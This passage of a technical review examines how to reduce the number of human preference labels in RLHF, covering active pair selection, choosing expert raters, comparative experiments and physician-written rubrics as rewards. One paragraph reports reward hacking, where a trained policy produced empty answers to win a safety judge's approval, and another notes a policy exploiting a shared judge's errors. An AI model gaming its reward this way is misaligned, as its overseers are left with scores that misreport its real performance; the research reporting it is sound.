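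The algorithm asks a person only if its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$. Each label reduces the uncertainty in some direction of the $d$-dimensional feature space, so the algorithm needs at most about $d/\Gamma^2$ labels before no pair exceeds the threshold. To identify the best answers reliably, $\Gamma$ must be about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, which gives a bound of about $d/(\Delta^2/d)=d^2/\Delta^2$ labels. Halving the gap $\Delta$ or doubling the number of features therefore quadruples the bound.

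An earlier algorithm, AURORA, from *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023), also limits the number of questions. According to Ji and colleagues, however, its bound contains the cube of the number of possible answers. Removing that factor was an advance because the number of possible answers is enormous for a language model.

A project still cannot use the bound to set its labelling budget. The bound assumes that scores are a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows $\Delta$ in advance. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and $4{,}096^2$ is about 17 million, far more comparisons than any project in this field collects. Two good answers can also differ by a single word, which makes $\Delta$ tiny and the bound even larger. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does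 not cover their practical method.

### Can random prompts fail?

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts uniformly at random can leave a learner with a large error. In the paper's example, all but one of $N$ prompts provide the same information, and the remaining prompt depends on a feature that the others don't reveal. If $T$, the number of labels, is much smaller than $N$, random selection will probably miss that prompt, and the best fit to the other labels will get it wrong.

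With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the probability of this is at least 98%. The chosen answer then falls short by about 9.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, so people would almost always prefer the other one. When Das and colleagues let the algorithm choose the prompt and pair of answers with the greatest uncertainty, they can guarantee an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve it.

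But they measure error on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the same mistake amounts to less than a thousandth of a point, and most users would never see it. The result shows that random sampling can fail badly on rare cases, not that it usually does. A developer with more labels than prompts could also cover every prompt. For a model that answers questions about medicines, though, the developer may have hired a doctor precisely to judge rare drug interactions.

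### Why some bounds explode

Many of the bounds proved for online RLHF grow exponentially with the range of possible scores, $R_{\max}$. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the Bradley–Terry curve, which is almost flat when one answer is much better than the other.

If two good answers score 10 and 11 and a poor one scores 0, the poor answer would beat the 10-point answer about once in 22,000 comparisons and the 11-point answer about once in 60,000. Learning which good answer is better by comparing each with the poor one would take a huge number of labels. When the good answers are compared with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough to detect that. Algorithms that always compare new answers with the starting model's run into this problem as the policy improves.

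In each training interval, Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed comparison policy. The newly trained policy then becomes the comparison policy for the next interval. SE-POPO's optimism also differs from that of earlier algorithms, which favour answers whose *score* might be very high. It favours answers whose *probability of beating the comparison policy* might be high.

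The proof depends on a relation between scores and win probabilities. If an answer scores at most one point more than the comparison answer, the gap between its score and the best answer's is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the gap between their win probabilities. With a score range of 10, that multiplier is 200, compared with about 22,000 on the flat part of the curve. The number of labels needed then grows polynomially with $R_{\max}$ instead of exponentially.

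How much this matters depends on how consistently people prefer one answer. If raters pick the better answer 80% of the time, the score difference is only about 1.4, where the curve is still fairly steep. Very large differences arise mainly when one answer is plainly right, and a program can often check such answers without human labels. The important exception is specialist questions that have a definite answer but no automatic check.

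An optimistic algorithm can also ask about the wrong pair of answers. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe a case with three possible answers, where the best scores 1 and the other two score 0. If the early comparisons leave out the best answer, an optimistic algorithm that measures uncertainty relative to that answer will favour the two poor ones, because how they compare with it is still uncertain. It then compares the poor answers with each other, which can never resolve that uncertainty.

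With a score range of 1 and a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, Li and Yan's theorem gives at least a 16% chance that the policy remains half a point below the best achievable value for about 11,000 rounds. To address this, they compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy and measure uncertainty relative to the current policy. They prove that this avoids exponential growth, but only for a problem with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

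### Choosing the person

So far every rater has been interchangeable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, consider people whose reliability differs from one question to the next. They add a reliability factor $b$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b\,(r_1-r_2)}}$$

At $b=0$ the person chooses at random, and a larger $b$ makes the choice follow the true scores more closely. Each person has their own $b$ for each question, so a cardiologist might have a high value for questions about heart drugs and a low one for questions about contract law. The expertise problem is for the system to choose questions and people well without knowing these values.

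If $b$ is known, the weight $p(1-p)$ that a comparison carries in fitting a reward model becomes $b^2p(1-p)$, its Fisher information about the score difference. Here $p$ is the probability of picking the better answer. For two answers whose scores differ by 1, three illustrative judges compare as follows:

| Judge | Reliability $b$ | Picks the better answer | Information per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
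| Specialist | 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| Lay rater, familiar subject | 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| Lay rater, unfamiliar subject | 0.2 | 55% | 0.01 |

At $150 an hour for a specialist and $31 for a lay rater, with equal time per comparison, the lay rater supplies more than twice as much information per dollar as the specialist on topics the lay rater knows. On unfamiliar topics, the specialist supplies more than eight times as much per dollar as the lay rater. It therefore makes sense to save specialists' time for questions on which others are close to guessing.

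Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Four artificial teachers, each reliable in a different region of the task, compared short stretches of behaviour. In some runs the learner asked a teacher at random, and in others it always asked the most reliable teacher for the question. Asking the most reliable teacher raised the average final score from 259 to 890 on the walking task and from 396 to 756 on the pole task. Each average covers only five runs. The gain on the walking task is far too large to be luck, but results on the pole task varied so much between runs that the gain there could partly be luck.

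Some questions compared behaviour from different regions, so no teacher was competent to answer them. To avoid such questions, the researchers tried asking only about similar stretches of behaviour. This lowered the average on the pole task to 580, possibly because comparing near-identical stretches provides little information. When the researchers chose questions by both similarity and disagreement in an ensemble, the average rose to 794. In RLHF for language models, both answers respond to the same prompt, so this problem should be less common, though a question about medical negligence still needs both a doctor and a lawyer.

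The experiment shows how much a system can gain from knowing who is good at what, but not how to find out, because the program that picked the best teacher was given the true reliabilities. A real system would have to estimate them, for instance from how consistently each person judges similar questions, which uses some of the labels the method is meant to save. Professional qualifications can provide an initial estimate without using any labels.

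### Choosing the question and the person together

The most useful question may depend on who is available to answer it. Liu and colleagues describe a framework that chooses the question and the person together, using *D-optimal design*, a standard method from the statistics of experiments. Each possible label would add to a matrix that records how much is known about every direction in feature space. The method picks the question and person whose label would increase the matrix's determinant the most, which roughly means reducing the total volume of uncertainty the most.

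Suppose a reward model depends on two features, style and the accuracy of drug doses, and existing labels provide 9 units of information about style and 1 about doses. The determinant is $9\times1=9$. A lay rater's label on style adds one unit, which raises the determinant to $10\times1=10$. A doctor's label on doses also adds one unit but raises the determinant to $9\times2=18$. If a lay rater's label on doses adds only 0.1 units, the determinant becomes $9\times1.1=9.9$. The design therefore sends the dose question to the doctor, and asks lay raters about style if only they are free.

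The same calculation can include prices. The doctor's label increases the logarithm of the determinant by 0.69, more than six times the 0.11 from the lay rater's label on style. The doctor costs about five times as much, so asking the doctor about doses is still the better purchase, but only until a few more labels have reduced the uncertainty about doses.

Earlier methods for choosing annotators often assigned each person a single fixed reliability. The joint framework lets reliability vary with the type of conversation, which suits specialists much better. Liu and colleagues caution that optimal designs often rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

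A more serious problem for specialist work is that these models treat a poor judge's mistakes as random. With any positive $b$, a person picks the better answer more than half the time, so enough lay labels would give the right result. But lay raters who share a mistake, like those who preferred the unsound legal answer, behave as if $b$ were negative. A system that assumes $b$ is positive will count their agreement as evidence that the unsound answer is better, and the ensemble may become so confident that the selection rule never sends the question to a lawyer. To guard against this, a developer could send specialists a small random sample of questions, including some on which the model appears certain.

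## How many labels does choosing the comparisons save?

Results vary widely. In the most favourable experiment, a method that trains online and chooses its comparisons needed less than a tenth as many labels as offline training. In the least favourable, a selection rule did no better than picking pairs at random. Models supplied all the labels in both experiments, and nobody seems to have published a test with specialists.

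### A tenfold saving with a simulated rater

Asghari and colleagues, whose rule for choosing pairs opened the previous section, reported the tenfold saving. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts from an internal Google collection covering writing, coding, science and other common uses. Each prompt produced one comparison.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, much larger than the Gemma policy and trained on real people's judgements, replaced human raters. It scored both answers, the Bradley–Terry formula converted the scores into each answer's probability of winning, and the program drew the winner at random with those probabilities. The simulated rater was therefore inconsistent about close pairs, as people are.

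The experiment compared the offline, periodic and online procedures with a fourth, which also chooses the pairs:

| Procedure | Whose answers the rater compares | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model's | Random |
| Periodic | Those of a policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Those of the current policy, updated after every 64 labels | Two of sixteen, at random |
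| Information-directed exploration | Those of the current policy, updated after every 64 labels | The two of sixteen on which 100 ensemble members disagree most |

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. That reduction would cut the earlier specialist budget from $3.5 million to $350,000.

However, the simulated rater also judged the final win rates. A policy that quickly learns the rater's quirks will look data-efficient even if people don't share those quirks. Using a judge that wasn't involved in training would have made the test stronger.

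### How much comes from training online?

Going from offline to online training changes several things at once. The rater sees fresh answers, and the policy and the reward model both learn continuously. Offline, the policy learns from random pairs of its own answers, while online it also learns from the best and worst of sixteen, as scored by the reward model. After each batch of labels, the online policy also trains on another 64 prompts that no rater sees.

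Earlier versions of online training improved for a while and then collapsed. To prevent the collapse, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to the training signal for each answer. Without the nudge, the signal is the predicted probability that the answer beats the other one, minus one half. If that probability is 0.7 for one answer, its signal is +0.2 and the other's is −0.2. A nudge of 0.02, chosen here only for illustration, changes the signals to +0.22 and −0.18.

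The nudge prevented the collapse. Returning to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate also helped, but gave worse results. The paper doesn't explain why the nudge works. One possibility is that making an answer less likely makes other text more likely, including nonsense, so a policy with equal pushes up and down can slowly drift away from sensible answers. The nudge shifts probability towards text that the policy already produces.

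The effect of choosing the comparisons is much easier to isolate in the step from online training to information-directed exploration. Both procedures draw sixteen answers and train the policy in the same way, so nearly all the difference in results comes from which pair the rater sees. The exploration method also gives its reward model a larger final network, but enlarging that network did not improve the other procedures.

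Asghari and colleagues plot a separate curve for each procedure but give a figure only for the combined saving. According to The Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the curves show that plain online and periodic training help, but less than the full method. Choosing the pairs therefore accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. For example, if online training alone needed a third as many labels as offline training, choosing the pairs would reduce the number by a further factor of about 3.3.

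Periodic training is of little use as a baseline for small budgets. Its first update comes after 25,600 comparisons, so at 20,000 it is still the same as offline training. A specialist project would probably update its model weekly, after about 2,000 comparisons from the fifty part-time specialists imagined earlier, and none of the four procedures works on that schedule.

### The projected thousandfold saving

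Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline training on a billion. To get there, they fitted the same kind of curve to the win rate $w$ of each method after $n$ labels:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The win rate is 50% when $n=a$ and climbs towards 100% as $n$ grows. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Collecting ten times as many labels removes about a fifth of them if $b=0.1$ and more than a third if $b=0.2$.

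Setting the two curves equal gives the number of labels, $m$, that offline training needs to match exploration with $n$ labels:

$$m=a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{exp}}}\right)^{k},\qquad k=\frac{b_{\text{exp}}}{b_{\text{off}}}$$

The saving, $m/n$, therefore grows in proportion to $n^{k-1}$. The paper's text does not give the fitted exponents, but their ratio, $k$, follows from the reported savings. When the number of labels increases 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the saving rises from 10 to 1,000. So $50^{k-1}=100$, and $k$ is about 2.2.

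A small error in this ratio changes the projection a great deal. Keeping the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels fixed, the saving at a million would be:

| Ratio of exponents, $k$ | Saving at a million labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 70-fold |
| 1.8 | 230-fold |
| 2.2 (implied by the paper) | 1,000-fold |
| 2.5 | 3,500-fold |

The offline curve has to be extrapolated much further than the other one, to a billion labels, which is 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts for. The curves may not both keep approaching 100% over such a distance. If offline training levelled off at 80%, no number of labels would let it match a method that reached 85%, and the saving would be infinite. If exploration levelled off first, the saving would shrink. Comparing the methods at this scale also has little practical meaning, since collecting a billion labels at seven minutes each would take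 117 million hours.

The same formula predicts smaller savings for small projects, with a twofold saving at 5,000 labels and none below about 2,800. It may fit poorly with so few labels, but a specialist programme that can collect 2,000 comparisons should not count on a tenfold saving.

### Flat curves and weak returns

A small improvement in quality can correspond to a large saving in labels. Suppose offline training reaches a win rate of 70% and a new method reaches 73% with the same labels. Offline training would need 2.9 times as many labels to reach 73% if $b=0.1$, and 8.2 times as many if $b=0.05$. The same gain in win rate therefore looks like a larger label saving when offline training improves more slowly with additional labels.

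Asghari and colleagues cite *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that current methods gain little from more preference data. That study did find a plateau, but the extra data were prompts for training the policy. With more than 200,000 prompts and a fixed reward model, the policy's reward kept rising while its results in mathematics and coding soon levelled off. The reward model received no new labels during that training, so the plateau is weak evidence of what more human judgements would do.

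The reward model itself kept improving when Hou and colleagues trained it on more data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions and varied the number of questions and of solutions to each. For a training set of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question, and the improvement was almost linear in the number of questions. Solutions in mathematics are right or wrong, so the result may not apply to preferences, but it suggests that specialists should judge one pair on each of many prompts before judging several pairs on the same prompt.

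*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found that raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse, and attributed this to a shortage of good prompts.

The gain from RLHF also depends on the size of the policy. Hou and colleagues found that RLHF with the same 32-billion-parameter reward model improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by 4.4 points on average, but a 200-billion-parameter policy by only 1.9. The studies in this section that train a policy on chosen comparisons all use policies of 9 billion parameters or fewer, so their gains could be smaller in the leading models.

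### One-sixth of the data, with an AI judge

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods of choosing pairs of answers to compare, using about 60,000 prompts. Thirty publicly available models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered every prompt. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated each answer's score and how uncertain that estimate was, and the method being tested picked two of the thirty answers. An AI judge, Qwen3-235B, then rated both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following the instructions, and the answer with the higher average rating was treated as the preferred one.

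The team used each set of labelled pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter policy with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table gives each model's improvement over the starting model in percentage points. The policy's figure is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's comes from RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy | Reward model |
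|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which answer wins | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (one likely best answer, one likely worst) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB (largest gap that is still plausible) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| DeltaQwen (a large model's answer against a tiny model's, no judging) | +13.7 | +10.0 |

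The two rules that select for large gaps in quality (fourth and fifth rows) each produced a better policy with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random choice did with 60,000. The claim that the method needs one-sixth of the data comes from this result. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs, a third fewer, to match the full dataset.

Large gaps help because DPO learns from the text of the two answers as well as from the label. A very good answer paired with a very bad one gives it a clear example to follow, even when the label is so predictable that it carries little information.

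However, nobody needs to supply a label that anyone could have guessed. DeltaQwen assumes that an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model is better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family. It used no judgements and produced the best policy in the table. Much of the apparent saving in labels therefore comes from finding useful pairs of texts, and we can learn little from it about how to use a specialist's judgement. DeltaQwen's poor result for the reward model fits this reading, because a reward model has to learn what separates good answers from nearly good ones.

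The large gaps also depend on having very different models in the pool. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, the gain from double reversed Thompson sampling fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With five of the largest and five of the smallest, the gain was still 9.0 points. A developer who wants comparisons of its own model's answers will have a pool more like the 15 largest models, with no obviously bad answers to choose.

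The benefit of choosing the comparisons also depends on the training method. On the full dataset, SimPO, a relative of DPO, improved the policy by 16.6 points with random pairs and by 18.1 points with pairs chosen by double reversed Thompson sampling. That 1.5-point difference is about as large as the variation between repeated SimPO runs.

Tuning the method with human labellers would also take labels that the reported counts leave out. For each selection rule, the team tuned three settings of the ensemble, with 12 possible combinations, and kept whichever gave the best results. This was easy because the AI judge had scored all the answers in advance. Each combination chooses different pairs, so people would have to provide new labels for each one. Asghari and colleagues also developed their procedures by trial and error, and their count of 20,000 labels covers only the final run. A specialist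 project would have to fix its settings beforehand, perhaps by rehearsing with an AI judge.

### Choosing pairs without a reward model

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, choose the comparisons with the policy itself, using the score $r_\theta(x,y)$ that it implies for each answer under DPO. Their method calculates how a change in each of the model's weights would affect the difference between two answers' scores, and picks the pair with the largest value of

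$$\big\|\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}}$$

The matrix $V$ records the directions that earlier choices covered. A pair gets a high value if labeling it would move the weights in a direction that few earlier labels did. A language model has billions of weights, so the method calculates the gradient only for a small set of added weights and then compresses it to 8,192 numbers.

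In each round, the policy generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs, and ActiveDPO chose 50 to be labelled. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. Reward models trained on people's judgements supplied the labels and also scored the results. ActiveDPO's policies generally scored higher than those trained on random pairs, for three models with two to seven billion parameters. Lin and colleagues compare the methods at equal budgets and do not estimate how many labels ActiveDPO saves. They add that selection methods tend to perform more alike when models are larger or labels are very noisy.

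In a side experiment, they fine-tuned the same Gemma model on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three sets of comparisons. One set of comparisons produced the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. Specialist labels chosen to suit the current model may therefore be less useful for its successor, whereas a random sample doesn't favour either model.

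*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from choosing the comparisons. The study trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, on tasks that tested harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with three runs for most settings. Its selection rule first takes the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap between the policy's implied scores.

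With models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family as judges, random choice was ahead every time. In the test with GPT-5 itself, the policy trained on random pairs beat the starting model 54.7% of the time. The policy trained on chosen pairs beat it 49.0% of the time, which is no improvement. On harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, one small model's win rate was 85.1% with random pairs and 66.4% with chosen pairs. That model and two others scored slightly better on general benchmarks when trained on chosen pairs. With weaker judges, random choice was ahead in some tests and behind in others.

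Choosing pairs sometimes prevented a large drop in general benchmark scores. In the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points with random pairs, depending on the judge, and its scores barely changed with chosen pairs. Results varied so much between runs that a collapse in one run out of three could explain most of the 9.6-point loss. But on instruction-following, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with either method under one judge, and under another judge Llama-3.2-3B collapsed with chosen pairs and improved with random ones.

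These collapses are cases of reward hacking. In one run, Gemma-2B's answers grew shorter until every sampled answer was empty, yet its win rate rose above 70%. The judge was a safety reward model, and empty answers are harmless. A win rate from a weak judge is therefore poor evidence of how well any selection method works.

Choosing the comparisons also took 20.2 times as long per cycle of asking and training, 181 seconds against 9. Oh and colleagues treat this as a serious objection, which it is when a fast AI judge supplies the labels. But a seven-minute comparison by a specialist costs $17.50, so three extra minutes on one graphics processor would be well worth it if they saved even one label per cycle.

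### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost everything that could matter:

| Study | What the labels train | Where the answers come from | What the rule looks for | Result against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | A reward model, which trains the policy | Current policy, 16 per prompt | Disagreement in an ensemble | Better, with no separate figure |
| Melikidze and colleagues | The policy, by DPO | 30 other models | A large gap, scored by an ensemble | One-sixth of the labels |
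| Lin and colleagues | The policy, by DPO | Current policy, 3 per prompt | New directions of change in the weights | Usually better, less so for larger models |
| Oh and colleagues | The policy, by DPO | Current policy | A large gap, scored by the policy itself | No consistent gain |

Choosing pairs with large score gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues, perhaps because of where the scores came from. In DPO, a pair changes the policy in proportion to $1-\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the policy's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.018 when the policy already favours the preferred answer by 4, so a pair with that gap changes the policy about a twenty-eighth as much. A rule that looks for large gaps in the policy's own scores will therefore tend to pick pairs the policy has already learned.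 Lin and colleagues saw this with a similar rule, which on one model did well in the first round and then fell behind random choice.

The two answers in each *ActiveUltraFeedback* pair had a large gap between them, according to a separate scorer. DPO started with no preference between the two answers, so each pair had its full effect. The scorer also started with useful information because it used the internal representation of a strong existing reward model. Its estimates would be less reliable in a field without such a model, such as a narrow branch of medicine.

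Oh and colleagues call their rule uncertainty-based, although it selects pairs about which the policy is confident. *CoAct* (2026) implements a rule from the same earlier paper in the opposite way, choosing the pairs about which the policy is least certain. The negative result is therefore evidence against one rule and provides little evidence about ensembles, which Oh and colleagues did not test.

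The sharper conflict is over picking the most uncertain pair. This worked well for Asghari and colleagues, but in *ActiveUltraFeedback* almost the same rule did worse than random choice at training a policy. The rule mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality was hard to predict and often poor, and DPO then trained directly on those answers. Asghari and colleagues instead use labels on uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, which then labels the best and worst answers for the policy to learn from. They also report that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive.

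The second arrangement makes more sense when human time is scarce, because people label the pairs that the reward model can't, and the reward model labels the obvious ones. DPO on its own has to use the same pairs for both purposes, which may be why choosing them well has been so hard.

### What is known about real people's labels

The closest evidence comes from tests on labels that people had already given for other purposes. Melo and colleagues found their saving of a third this way, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also tests its selection method on existing preference datasets. In these tests, the method can only choose among pairs that people have already judged, so the tests cannot include a policy that keeps writing new answers.

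*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection mainly on simulated control tasks rather than language, using artificial labels without errors. With recorded judgements from crowdworkers instead, no method predicted the choices well, and none did better by selecting comparisons actively than by selecting them at random. The methods assumed a single annotator, so disagreement between the crowdworkers may be the cause, and specialists disagree with one another too.

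People differ from the simulated rater in ways that could reduce the saving. They get tired, and they don't exactly follow the Bradley–Terry formula that the simulated rater uses and the learner assumes. Selection rules may also favour harder pairs, which could make people's labels noisier. If people judge random pairs with 80% accuracy but chosen pairs with 70%, the information in each label drops from 0.28 bits to 0.12. The chosen pairs would then have to be more than twice as relevant to save any labels.

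Choosing comparisons in small batches also adds waiting time. At 64 labels per update, collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 rounds. If specialists returned each batch the next day, training would last ten months, although fifty specialists could judge all the comparisons in about nine weeks. Larger batches would shorten the training, but nobody has measured how much they would reduce the saving in labels.

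A direct test would not cost much. A developer could have specialists judge 1,000 random pairs and 1,000 chosen ones, train a policy on each set, and then have specialists make 400 blind comparisons between the two policies. At seven minutes each and $150 an hour, the 2,400 judgements would cost $42,000. A test of that size could miss a difference of less than about five percentage points, but it would probably detect the benefit of a method that saved nine labels in ten.

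## Can specialists write standards once instead of judging every answer?

Even with well-chosen comparisons, specialists still judge answers one pair at a time, and their labels don't record the reasons for their choices. If a doctor prefers an answer because it sends a patient with chest pain to hospital, the reward model may need many similar labels to learn that reason. The doctor could instead write the standard down once, as "Tells the patient to call an ambulance." An AI judge can then check every relevant answer the policy writes during training against that standard without taking any more of the doctor's time.

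### Training against a rubric

Researchers first used rubrics mainly to test models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used them to train one. Their method has five steps, and only the first could need a specialist:

1. A person or a model writes a rubric for each training prompt.
2. The policy writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. An AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets.
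4. A program turns these verdicts into a score.
5. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

One rubric in the study grades answers about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies the study's training weights to two invented answers, a brief one that gives the right dose and a thorough one that recommends 500 mEq.

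| Criterion | Weight | Brief answer, right dose | Thorough answer, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Interprets the blood result | 0.3 | no | yes |
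| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| **Score** | 5.3 in total | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 | 4.3/5.3 = 0.81 |

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the 16 answers average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the thorough answer gets $(0.81-0.60)/0.15=+1.4$ and the brief one gets −0.7, so training would make the wrong dose more likely. The brief answer would score higher only if the dose had a weight above 2.7 instead of 1.0.

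Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up marks for each criterion, though it is harder to see why an answer got its mark.

### What training on physicians' rubrics gained

The best-known collection of specialist-written rubrics is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and it covers 5,000 health conversations. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google Research, count more than 48,000 criteria, or almost ten per conversation. Assuming each criterion took five minutes to write, the total would be about 4,000 hours, compared with 23,300 hours for the 200,000 seven-minute comparisons budgeted earlier.

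A model checks whether answers meet the criteria, so its judgments have to match those of physicians. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with human graders on medical and scientific criteria. The models scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. That is within the range of agreement among human graders reported for HealthBench and a similar test. The best models therefore seem to apply a written criterion about as reliably as another person would, but cheaper models can be much worse.

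To see who has to write the rubric, Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts in several ways and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
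| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model derived from reference answers, so a specialist may only need to write one good answer per prompt and let a model turn it into criteria. But rubrics written without a reference answer scored 3.9 points lower.

Some of these gains may not be real. GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training and also graded the main HealthBench tests, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored well on both. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that needs no rubric, provides better evidence. On that test, rubric training beat training on an AI judge's plain ratings by up to 7% in relative terms.

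Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, got slightly better results from the same physicians' criteria. They trained four models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, using one group of criteria at a time, such as completeness or accuracy, instead of adding all the criteria together. This raised the score on the remaining 1,000 conversations from 0.556 to 0.576 for the smallest model and from 0.762 to 0.788 for the largest. Combining the groups makes the sampled answers' scores more alike, which weakens the training signal. The combined scores varied about half as much as the separate scores for most groups.

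### How many prompts can one rubric cover?

In HealthBench, specialists' criteria for a conversation can be used to grade every answer to it, but each new conversation needs new criteria. A general list for all prompts would take less of specialists' time, but the one Gunjal and colleagues tried, with criteria such as conciseness and correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because it left out what particular questions required.

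Zhang and colleagues developed RubricsTree as a compromise. A panel led by an experienced physician reviewed 4,000 real questions to a personal health assistant and arranged just over 100 yes-or-no criteria in a tree, from broad topics down to specific checks. For each question, a language model starts at the top and follows only the relevant branches, so a question about sleep does not trigger checks on emergency referral. The resulting grades were compared with those of six other experts, and agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An existing method based on general principles scored 0.43.

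Using the tree as a training reward raised the HealthBench scores of Qwen models by up to 66.7%. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 15 to 25 points would count as 66.7%. Even so, about a hundred reusable criteria seem to have provided a useful training signal for conversations that had needed tens of thousands of individual criteria.

The investment firm Vanguard used even less expert time. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, checked an AI judge's scores against the experts' grades, and then trained on 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each. The total of 632,000 rewrites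 was about 6,300 times the number the experts had graded.

The trained model found the right document among the top three results up to 6% more often than models trained on a pass-or-fail reward. Part of this gain probably comes from finer scoring rather than from expertise. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with identical scores, and under a pass-or-fail reward, if each rewrite has a 10% chance of passing, all eight in a group fail $0.9^8=43\%$ of the time. The reward also included an automatic check for documents containing the known answer. The experiment shows how far 100 judgements can be spread, but its questions came from a public general-knowledge dataset, so it doesn't show how well those judgements would work on real financial questions.

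### OpenAI's clinicians

OpenAI's work on conversations with people in distress is probably the largest published use of specialists' written guidance in a deployed product. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part over several months. Some wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, some analysed or rated the models' answers, and some advised on the general approach.

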